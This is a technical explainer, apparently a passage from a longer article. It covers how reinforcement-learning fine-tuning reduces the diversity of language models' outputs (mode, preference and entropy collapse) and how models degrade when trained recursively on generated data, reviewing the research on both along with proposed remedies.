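Correct-solution mode collapse occurs when training makes this number substantially smaller than it was at the start. In this example, training raises the share of correct answers from 40% to 90% in two different ways:

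| | Wrong | Algebra | Geometry | Induction | Effective modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60% | 20% | 12% | 8% | 2.8 |
| Trained policy A | 10% | 45% | 27% | 18% | 2.8 |
| Trained policy B | 10% | 81% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 1.5 |

Policy A has moved probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing the right answers' relative probabilities, so by this definition it has lost no variety. Policy B has kept only 53% of its effective modes.

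The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six reinforcement-learning methods. One method, GTPO, pushed token entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, yet the policies it trained kept 84% and 86% of their effective modes. Policies trained with the other methods kept 89% or more. Entropy can fall much further than the number of modes partly because wrong responses tend to have higher token entropy than right ones, even among responses to the same problem. A policy that learns to avoid errors therefore also lowers its average entropy.

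Losing modes may still matter when users can draw many samples. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 responses is correct. Among the trained 7-billion-parameter policies, those that kept more modes always had a higher pass@64, though there were only five policies, each from a single training run. Training the smaller model with GTPO raised the accuracy of its most likely answer on MATH-500 from 48.6% to 61.0% but lowered its pass@64 from 92.8% to 85.6%. The effective number of modes can't fully measure such a loss because it is undefined for problems that the policy no longer solves at all.

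### The 2022 post on text-davinci-002

The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model. It entered AI alignment discussions through *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. The model gave almost the same answer every time it was asked "are bugs real?", often with a probability above 99% for each token. It strongly favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, while the older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Janus also raised the sampling temperature, which flattens each next-token distribution. The answers barely changed at 1.4 and soon turned into nonsense at 1.9.

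In the post's original title, Janus blamed RLHF, but later added a correction after several credible sources reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, according to the 2023 post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, had no such preference for 97, and over several prompts its choice of numbers was not consistently less varied than the base model's.

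Mode collapse therefore doesn't require RLHF, but the choice of one number is a narrow test of whether RLHF causes it. A commenter on the 2023 post found text-davinci-003's poems much more alike than its predecessor's. The commenter also recalled alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a policy that ended every story with a wedding party. The events before the party could vary so much that token entropy would look normal.

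### Why maximising reward favours one response

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that reward maximisation removes variety even when the reward is correct. Expected reward is the average of the responses' rewards, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the response with the highest reward. If the two highest-scoring stories score 0.90 and 0.89, the best policy writes the first one every time. It can produce more than one response only if they tie exactly for the highest reward.

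Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It differs from over-optimisation, which depends on errors in the proxy reward. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it, since a policy that had tried every response would still earn the most reward by repeating the highest-scoring one. Korbak and colleagues accept that in a task such as translation, users may want only the best output. Even there, a full distribution can show how uncertain the policy is, and developers can often get a better answer by combining several samples than by taking the single most likely output.

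The KL penalty changes which policy is best. For a single prompt, the penalised objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ add up to 1. It doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained policy as an approximation of the posterior.

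At this optimum, every response that the reference model could write keeps some probability, and two responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. How much diversity it preserves depends on $\beta$.

### Preference collapse

Suppose people prefer one answer to another by 60 to 40, and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfectly accurate reward model would separate their scores by $\log(0.6/0.4)=0.405$. In the optimal policy, the ratio of their probabilities is then

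$$e^{0.405/\beta}=1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ the ratio is 1.5, so the policy gives the answers 60% and 40% of the time, the same rates at which people prefer them. With $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58.

| $\beta$ | People split 60:40 | People split 80:20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 : 40 | 80 : 20 |
| 0.5 | 69 : 31 | 94 : 6 |
| 0.1 | 98 : 2 | 99.9999 : 0.0001 |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of $\beta$ as 0.01 to 0.1, so the bottom row is the realistic one. Developers can't simply choose a larger value, because a high $\beta$ also keeps the policy close to the original model, which is less well aligned with what people want (*Diverse Preference Optimization*, 2025).

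Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for cases where the policy almost completely ignores minority preferences. They discuss the effect of $\beta$, but their main concern is an unbalanced reference model. If the reference model gives the first of two answers a probability of 99%, but people prefer the second by 60 to 40, the optimal policy still gives the first answer 98.5% of the time, even with $\beta=1$.

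The label's meaning has since shifted. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with the term but applies it to what happens in training without any KL penalty, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. *Diverse Preference Optimization* calls the loss of variety in RLHF "alignment collapse", a term other papers use for failures of iterated training and for the loss of safety in fine-tuning.

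### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues looked for a regularisation term that would make the policy's probabilities match the reward model's preferences exactly. They write the objective as the expected value of $r(x,y)+R(\pi(y\mid x))$ and ask which functions $R$ have the optimum $\pi\propto e^{r}$. Any such function must satisfy the differential equation

$$\pi R''(\pi)+2R'(\pi)+\frac{1}{\pi}=0,$$

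whose solution is $R(\pi)=-\log\pi$, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. The method, preference matching, therefore drops the reference model and adds an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. In the example, the policy gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time, however unbalanced the reference model was.

Without a reference model, however, only low reward keeps the policy from writing nonsense, and nonsensical strings far outnumber sensible ones. Suppose one good answer scores 5 and a million meaningless strings score −5 each. The answer has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$ and the strings have a combined weight of $10^6 \times e^{-5} \approx 6{,}738$, so the optimal policy writes nonsense 98% of the time. In an experiment with OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, preference matching raised perplexity from about 7 to 2,344.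 Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so the trained policy was close to choosing tokens at random.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and an ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. They compared it with standard RLHF on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using three thresholds and three values of $\beta$. They measured the mismatch as the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's on pairs of responses. With $\beta=1$ and a threshold of 0.3, this divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for the Llama model.

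The mismatch was smaller than under standard RLHF in all 18 comparisons. But entropy was also lower in all 18, even though the method is built on an entropy bonus, and perplexity was higher. The mismatch measure also has a weakness, because it compares the probabilities of two exact strings. If each token has a probability of about one half, ten extra tokens make a response about a thousand times less likely. The measure would also miss a minority view that a policy expresses in thousands of different wordings, each of them improbable.

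Slocum and colleagues later tested the same idea in a more flexible form and measured the variety of the responses' content. They split the KL penalty into its two parts, a cross-entropy term that rewards staying likely under the reference model and an entropy term that rewards variety. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the parts separate weights $\beta$ and $\alpha$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,e^{r/\alpha}.$$

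Setting $\alpha=\beta$ gives standard RLHF. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.2$, the 60:40 preference becomes 88:12 instead of 98:2. The ratio $\alpha/\beta$ acts like a sampling temperature for whole responses, so changing it preserves their ranking. Raising the ordinary sampling temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, which increases the chance of a nonsensical token at every step.

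The researchers trained Mistral-7B models with Soft Preference Learning and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferences without a separate reward model. In conversation, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine combinations of three quality measures and three diversity measures. Other ways of sampling from the DPO model did as well or better on three of the nine. The researchers also drew 128 answers to each problem in a set of mathematics problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning needed 84 samples to match DPO with 128. On easy and medium problems, plain DPO did best.

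Full matching, with $\alpha=1$, was not the best setting. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the preference data may be the reason. Raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset used for the conversation tests, and much of that disagreement may have been error. Preference counts alone don't distinguish error from real differences in preference. If 40% of people sincerely prefer the second answer, a policy that almost never gives it misrepresents them, but if their choices are mistakes, the same policy corrects them, as a majority vote would.

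### Popular responses that crowd out others

The KL-penalised optimum describes where training would end if it ran perfectly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how a policy loses variety on the way. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ is its advantage, gradient ascent on the expected reward changes the balance between two outcomes at the rate

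$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The advantage is multiplied by the probability because training reinforces an outcome only when the policy samples it. Suppose two outcomes both earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and the other 50% goes to outcomes that earn nothing. Both good outcomes have an advantage of 0.5, but the products are 0.15 and 0.10, so the more common one's lead grows. This drift slows as the bad outcomes disappear, because the advantages of the good ones approach zero.

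Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is a property of the objective and that entropy bonuses and KL penalties only counteract it. This is compatible with Korbak and colleagues' result, because a KL penalty changes the objective. At the new optimum, the probabilities of equally rewarded responses keep their original ratio.

The proposed remedy divides each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. If five of eight responses give one good answer and one gives another, rewards of 1 become 1.6 and 8. At equilibrium, each outcome's probability is proportional to its original reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, standard GRPO concentrated on one region even with an entropy bonus, while the modified version covered all four. The remedy also keeps mediocre outcomes, since an outcome worth half as much as the best is half as probable. It also requires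 a way to tell when two responses have the same outcome. In a mathematics problem where only the final answer counts, all correct solutions are one outcome, so the division does nothing to preserve different strategies.

The same crowding can make even the best response less likely. Suppose three responses have rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0 and probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. After one gradient step of size 1, the best response falls to 19.8%, the second rises to 71.4% and the third falls to 8.8%. The average reward still rises, from 0.865 to 0.876.

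Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call the extreme form of this "coverage collapse". They define coverage by the expected number of samples needed to see an optimal response. For a specially constructed problem with a single prompt, they prove that this number can start at 6 or less and become exponentially large while the average reward keeps rising. The policy then gets almost no signal from the optimal response, and training stalls for a very long time. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to let the policy approach the highest reward starts to pull it back only after coverage has collapsed. The proof shows that coverage collapse is possible but not how often it happens in language models.

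Huang and colleagues propose a strong penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which developers repeatedly reset to the latest policy. Each round makes a small, safe improvement, and the rounds together can reach the best response. However, this method doesn't preserve variety among good responses. If every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds with $\beta=1$ multiply the original probabilities by $e^{10r}$, the same as a single round with $\beta=0.1$, so the 60:40 preference again becomes 98:2.

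### How entropy falls in RLVR

Research on RLVR has concentrated on token entropy, which is easy to log. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 math problems, varying one part of the procedure at a time. With the usual settings and four updates per batch, entropy fell to 0.018 nats.

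Tokens with positive advantages caused most of the fall in entropy. A policy mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, and rewarding those tokens lowers entropy while penalising them raises it. Jin and colleagues tested this and found that entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and at 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or less. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that responses with negative advantages accounted for most of an entropy explosion.

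Clipping affects variety because it restrains unlikely tokens more than likely ones. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% never reaches the limit, because even a rise to 100% gives a ratio of only 1.11. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 let unlikely tokens gain more probability, and entropy ended at 0.54 nats, up from about 0.37. Loosening the lower limit instead let unlikely tokens lose more probability, and entropy ended at 0.016 nats.

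Reusing each batch for more updates amplified whichever trend in entropy the clipping limits had produced. Under the usual limits, entropy ended at 0.118 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 nats with four. Training on less varied problems also generally lowered entropy, although a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on the full set.

As entropy fell, the policy also became overconfident. It gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between them narrowed.

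Researchers disagree about what causes entropy collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists clipping, the geometry of the model's architecture and training dynamics among the existing explanations. It proposes another, that variance accumulates and gradually degrades the distribution the policy is training towards. These explanations could all be partly right, and Jin and colleagues' experiments at least show that developers can raise or lower entropy by changing the clipping limits or the weight on positive advantages.

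### What preserving entropy gains and costs

Jin and colleagues compared several remedies. An adaptive entropy bonus grows whenever entropy falls below a target. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov limit updates on tokens that have both a high probability and a high advantage. Their own method, Positive-Advantage Reweighting, multiplies the loss on positive-advantage tokens by a weight between 0 and 1. In the version shown here, the weight rises by 0.05 at each step when entropy is above 0.2 nats and falls by 0.05 when entropy is below that level.

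The table gives average accuracy over 64 responses, followed by pass@64, both in per cent. The mathematics figures cover five benchmarks. The other tasks are a coding benchmark and an instruction-following test, neither of which resembles the training data.

| Method | Final entropy | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.4 / 68.4 | 13.2 / 55.3 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 21.1 / 52.5 |
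| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 / 73.8 | 18.6 / 49.3 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 / 75.8 | 19.5 / 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 / 74.4 | 19.2 / 51.6 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 / 73.2 | 19.4 / 50.0 |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 / 73.5 | 18.7 / 44.3 |

The remedies raised pass@64 in mathematics by about 2 to 5 points, as one would expect from keeping more ways to solve a problem, but hardly changed average accuracy. Differences of a point or less probably mean little, because two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each, and one problem in either changes the pass@64 average by 0.7 points.

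The adaptive bonus kept entropy near its starting level while accuracy more than doubled, so a policy can improve without losing entropy. Keeping entropy isn't necessary for improvement, though, since a variant that added entropy to the advantage ended at 0.017 nats and had the second-highest average accuracy in mathematics, 45.5%.

Outside mathematics, every remedy in the table did worse than plain GRPO on both measures. Most of the drop in average accuracy came from coding, where GRPO scored 12.4%. Training only on advantages of zero or less scored 3.6%, and the other remedies scored between 5.9% and 7.9%. During training, coding accuracy was lower when entropy was higher (rank correlation −0.89). Jin and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so adding code to the training data might prevent the drop in coding accuracy.

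Training can also become unstable even when entropy is preserved. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with Clip-Cov broke down late in its run. Within 400 steps, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0.2%, as its responses ran to the length limit and almost none reached a final answer.

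## Models that degrade by training on earlier models' output

A language model can also lose variety without any reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer trains a model on human text, trains a second model on text generated by the first, and continues in the same way. The later models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and eventually they may produce little that resembles it. Researchers call this model collapse. Each model only imitates its training data, as in pretraining, with no reward involved, so the copying itself causes the damage. The damage builds up over successive models, whereas mode collapse happens within a single training run.

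### Rare items and finite samples

Suppose 1% of documents mention a certain rare bird, and a model has learned that rate perfectly. If it generates 100 documents to train the next model, one on average will mention the bird, but there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that none will. In that case, the bird is missing from the training data of the next model and every model after it. If exactly one document mentions the bird, the rate is still 1%, and the next sample carries the same risk. The chance of having lost the bird is 53% after two rounds and about 84% after ten.

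The rate can also go up, because a sample may happen to contain three such documents. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, show that the expected rate in the next round equals the current rate, which mathematicians call the martingale property. But rates of zero and 100% are permanent, so one item eventually takes over completely. Each item's chance of doing so equals its original share, so the bird disappears in 99% of cases and replaces everything else in the other 1%.

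Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurs in the original corpus. A word that occurs 1,000 times should last about 100 times as long as one that occurs ten times.

### Fitting a bell curve again and again

The same loop works with continuous data. The first $n$ numbers come from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each round estimates the mean and variance from the current numbers, then draws $n$ new ones from the fitted normal distribution. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, analyse the two estimates separately. If the variance stays at 1, the estimated mean drifts from the true mean in a random walk. Each round adds an independent error with variance $1/n$, so after $T$ rounds the squared error averages $T/n$.

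The variance estimate is correct on average in every round, yet the variance shrinks towards zero because each round multiplies it by a random factor whose average is 1. If the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, for example, one round of each would leave the variance at 0.75 of its starting value. In a few runs the variance grows enough to keep the average constant, while in nearly all the others it shrinks. With $n$ numbers per round, the typical variance falls by a fraction of about $1/n$ each round. The table shows the result for $n=100$ when every round estimates both quantities.

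| Rounds | Typical standard deviation | Squared error of the mean, averaged over many runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 10 |

The average in the last column is a poor guide to any single run. As the curve narrows, new samples lie closer to the current mean, so the mean moves less and less. In most runs it settles within two original standard deviations of the true mean. The average keeps growing because of rare runs in which the variance grows instead of shrinking. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens earlier results about averages into statements that hold in almost every run.

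### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the problem to a wide audience with a 2023 preprint, *The Curse of Recursion*, and a 2024 article in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. The article distinguishes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, where the rare cases are. In late collapse, it converges to a distribution that has little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance. Finite samples are the main cause, but the article describes two others. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when a single bell curve has to fit two separate clusters, and the training procedure may miss the best fit.

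The language experiment used Meta's OPT-125M and wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the real text and cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then generated the 64 tokens following each block, and these continuations became the training set for the next model. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity on real test text from 115 to 34. In one setting, later generations trained for five epochs on generated text alone. The article gives the resulting loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. In the other setting, each generation trained for ten epochs with a random 10% of the original data included, and performance fell only slightly. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers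 produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare cases were disappearing. They also produced some text that the first model never would have, so new errors were accumulating. Repetition was common, but it doesn't explain the decline, because perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

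In this design, every continuation began from a block of real text, which kept the generated data partly tied to the original data. But the models generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. The generated text was therefore narrower than the model's own distribution, even before any loss from finite sampling.

### Replacing the original data or adding to it

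In the first of those settings, each generation's data replaced the previous generation's. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping the data from every generation. They pretrained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. They used each trained model to generate a new dataset of the same size, either replaced the previous data with it or added it to that data, and then trained the next model from scratch on the result.

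Replacing the data raised the test loss for every model and sampling temperature, while accumulating it left the loss the same or lower. With replacement, the loss rose more at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, which suggests that beam search made the OPT-125M results worse.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers added a control in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated text. Quality still fell, though more slowly, which shows that the benefit of keeping the original data didn't come only from having a larger training set. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so "real" data in this experiment means the data that the first model learned from, not human writing.

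For linear regression, the difference has an exact form. Let $d$ be the number of input variables, $T$ the number of examples per round, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, and $c=\sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$ the first model's expected error. The error of the $n$th model is then

$$E_{\text{replace}}=c\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

Round $i$ contributes a share $1/i$ of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the estimate $1/i$ as much as it would alone and adds $1/i^2$ to the squared error. If developers instead replace the data each round with generated text, and the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of rounds, round $i$ adds $1/i$ and the total squared error grows without limit.

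| Model | Replace, constant size | Replace, growing size | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000th | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

The errors in the table are multiples of the first model's error. The third column agrees with a theorem by Xu and colleagues that, without the original data, the sample must grow faster than linearly with the number of rounds. Doubling the sample each round is enough and limits the squared error of a Gaussian mean to $2/n$, but by the twentieth round the developer would need about a million times the original sample.

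Accumulation keeps the error bounded but doesn't reduce it. In this regression, ignoring all the generated data would give an error of 1 instead of 1.64. Accumulation also worked less well for images than for text. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated pictures of faces, test error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad features such as gender but lost details such as glasses.

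### Eight definitions

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

- a catastrophic rise in average error on real data;
- any rise in that error compared with training on real data alone;
- an error that grows without limit over successive models;
- variance that shrinks towards zero;
- a change in the scaling law that relates performance to the amount of data;
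- the disappearance or merging of distinct groups (modes) in the real data;
- the disappearance of rare data;
- the appearance of invented data that the real distribution doesn't contain.

Many papers gave no explicit definition of model collapse, and some used several. Two groups described the same error curve correctly but disagreed about whether it showed collapse, because they defined the term differently. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on faces, adding synthetic images in each round. The error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. Alemohammad's group called this model collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same figure as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

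Schaeffer and colleagues also found shifts of meaning within *The Curse of Recursion*. It defines collapse by the loss of tails and the merging of modes, but its Gaussian theorem proves that an expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. That growth comes from the wandering mean. (Their equation has the contribution from the variance going to zero. It actually stays finite without vanishing, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

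In the preprint's OPT-125M experiment, perplexity rose, then fell, and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. A rise from 20 to 28, or 40%, would fit that range, so the figures in *Nature* probably show that rise. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the result isn't collapse under three of the eight definitions, but the invented text meets the last one.

Related terms also lack settled meanings. *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* (Keisha, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "knowledge collapse" for a loss of factual accuracy while the writing stays fluent. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) uses it for a decline towards a narrow and inaccurate set of ideas.

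### Are the worst forecasts realistic?

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the most alarming predictions assume that developers discard all their data after each model and train the next one only on the last one's output. In practice, training sets have grown, with Meta using 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Schaeffer and colleagues expect generated text to accumulate alongside human text and filtering to improve. Under those conditions, they forecast that average error will neither increase drastically nor grow without limit, but that models will lose some rare data, though they don't know how much or how quickly.

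Many web pages already contain AI-written text. ITPro's *What is model collapse* cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs that examined 900,000 English-language web pages. AI had written about 2.5% of them entirely, and another 71.7% mixed human and AI writing. Humans had written the remaining pages, about a quarter of the total, without AI.

Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that total collapse would take too long to matter. For the loop with discrete items, they say the expected number of rounds is proportional to the sample size $D$ times the entropy of the original distribution. With a quadrillion tokens of public text, that means trillions of models. The entropy factor can't be right in general. Each item in a sample is a copy of one in the sample before, and by a standard result from population genetics, all $D$ items trace back to a single ancestor after about $2D$ rounds on average, however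 varied the original data were. $2D$ is still enormous, so the conclusion about total collapse holds. But rare data can disappear much sooner. An item that occurs once in a quadrillion tokens has a 37% chance of missing the next sample of that size.

Critics can also reject the assumption that bounded error is good enough. Dohmatob and colleagues, quoted by Schaeffer and colleagues, write that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share vanishes. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) likewise compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation fails in the regression example. After 100 rounds the error is 1.63, whereas 100 rounds' worth of real data would reduce it to about 0.01. A developer who hoped to make up for a shortage of human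 text with generated text gains nothing from it.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that others may dispute their conditions, care more about settings other than pretraining, or prefer to be cautious. Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote both the position paper and the accumulation study that supports much of its case. The position paper's case is convincing against the prediction that synthetic web text will make future models useless, but it is weaker on the loss of rare data, because the theorems about accumulation concern average error.

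### How much fresh data is enough

Jangjoo and colleagues' paper has since appeared in *Physical Review Letters*. It covers exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the normal and Poisson distributions. In each round, the model is refitted to $M$ examples it generated and $m$ examples from outside. The loop always collapses when $m=0$ and the fitting uses ordinary maximum likelihood. Adding a single outside example in every round can prevent this, however large $M$ is. Using a prior, which pulls the parameters towards values chosen in advance, can also prevent it.

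King's College London's announcement, *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), presents one outside data point as enough to prevent collapse "in all cases". According to the paper, however, the benefit depends on the model, the prior and the source of the outside data. For a Poisson model, one outside example per round prevented collapse, but the prior tested did not.

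Avoiding collapse in this sense also doesn't make a model accurate. Suppose a Poisson model learns the average number of emails that arrive in an hour, and the true average is 5. Under the paper's formula, the fitted average eventually varies around 5 with a variance of $5/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of real counts per round. With one real count per round, the standard deviation is 1.6, the same as for an average of just two real counts. Adding a million generated counts per round wouldn't reduce it. With 100 real counts per round, the standard deviation falls to 0.16.

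*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) uses a stricter condition, requiring the model to stay within a fixed distance of a stable point. It shows that training meets this condition if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. Neither result gives a safe figure for a large language model. Jangjoo and colleagues warn that neural networks have far more parameters relative to their data than their theory assumes. King's College London reports similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple kind of neural network, and says the group still hopes to test larger models.

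### Models that learn from one another

On the web, models also train on text from other developers' models. Wu, Zhou and Su represent this as a network in which an arrow runs from model A to model B if B trains on A's output. Natural data sources and models that never update count as stable. A model is unstable if it keeps retraining and no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. The researchers prove that, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, collapse affects every unstable model and every model that learns from one, directly or through others.

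In their example, one model trains only on its own output and collapses. A second trains on both the first model's output and a stable source, and it also collapses. Good data therefore doesn't protect a model that keeps training on data from a closed loop. But a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if all that text traces back to stable sources. This fits the common practice of distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

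According to Wu, Zhou and Su's summary, *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) suggests that training on each other's outputs can also improve models while making them more alike.

Hodel and West tested whether a varied group of models resists collapse better than a single model. They divided a fixed amount of wikitext2 among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model for training, then pooled the text the copies generated and redistributed it as training data, for ten rounds. A single model did best over the first two or three rounds, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models had the lowest average perplexity. Sixteen models started badly because each was trained on only a sixteenth of the data, but they improved over time.

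Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text also helped in these experiments, though less than using more models. With only one or two models, collapse was worse for the 350-million-parameter version of OPT than for OPT-125M. All the models were tiny by current standards, and the main experiments used the same beam search as Shumailov and colleagues.

### Remedies

Keeping the original data is the best-supported remedy. It worked in both the theoretical analysis and the language-model experiments, and developers only need to store what they have collected. Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading laboratories already hold large collections of human text. But old text can't describe new events, so Shumailov and colleagues argue that developers also need a continuing supply of human data.

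Developers can also check generated data before training on it. For mathematics or code, they could use the automatic checks used in RLVR. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) cites studies in which verifying or correcting synthetic data prevented collapse, and a proof that filtering by the model's own confidence can prevent it. It also cites Qiao and colleagues' finding that selection can speed up collapse if the selected data are biased. For instance, a filter that keeps only conventional, fluent answers would remove rare material faster than random sampling does.

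A study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* changes the training loss instead. Its preprint, *ForTIFAI* (2025), observes that models are more confident about text they generated than about text they haven't seen. The proposed truncated cross-entropy ignores every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold $\gamma$:

$$\mathrm{TCE}(p_t)=\begin{cases}-\log p_t & \text{if } p_t\le\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{if } p_t>\gamma.\end{cases}$$

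With $\gamma=0.9$, a token to which the model gives a 95% probability contributes nothing, while one at 20% contributes its full loss of 1.61. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model predicts poorly. The rule works without labels for who wrote each text, but it also discards predictable tokens in human writing. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports that models using this method could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before showing signs of collapse. The method delays collapse but doesn't remove its cause. The team also released public tests for comparing remedies.

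To see whether a remedy is working, developers need to test successive models on the same human text and score rare subjects separately. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that performance on rare subjects declines early. It also lists falling entropy, fewer distinct phrases and rising probabilities for already common tokens as signs of collapse.

Separating human text from generated text depends on provenance, or records of where each text came from. Xie and Hu describe watermarks, which are statistical patterns that a model adds to its output so that software can later recognise that output and filter it out. A watermark only identifies text from models whose developers add one, and editing the text may weaken it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that AI developers share information about what their models have generated, but say it is unclear how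 anyone could track such text at scale.

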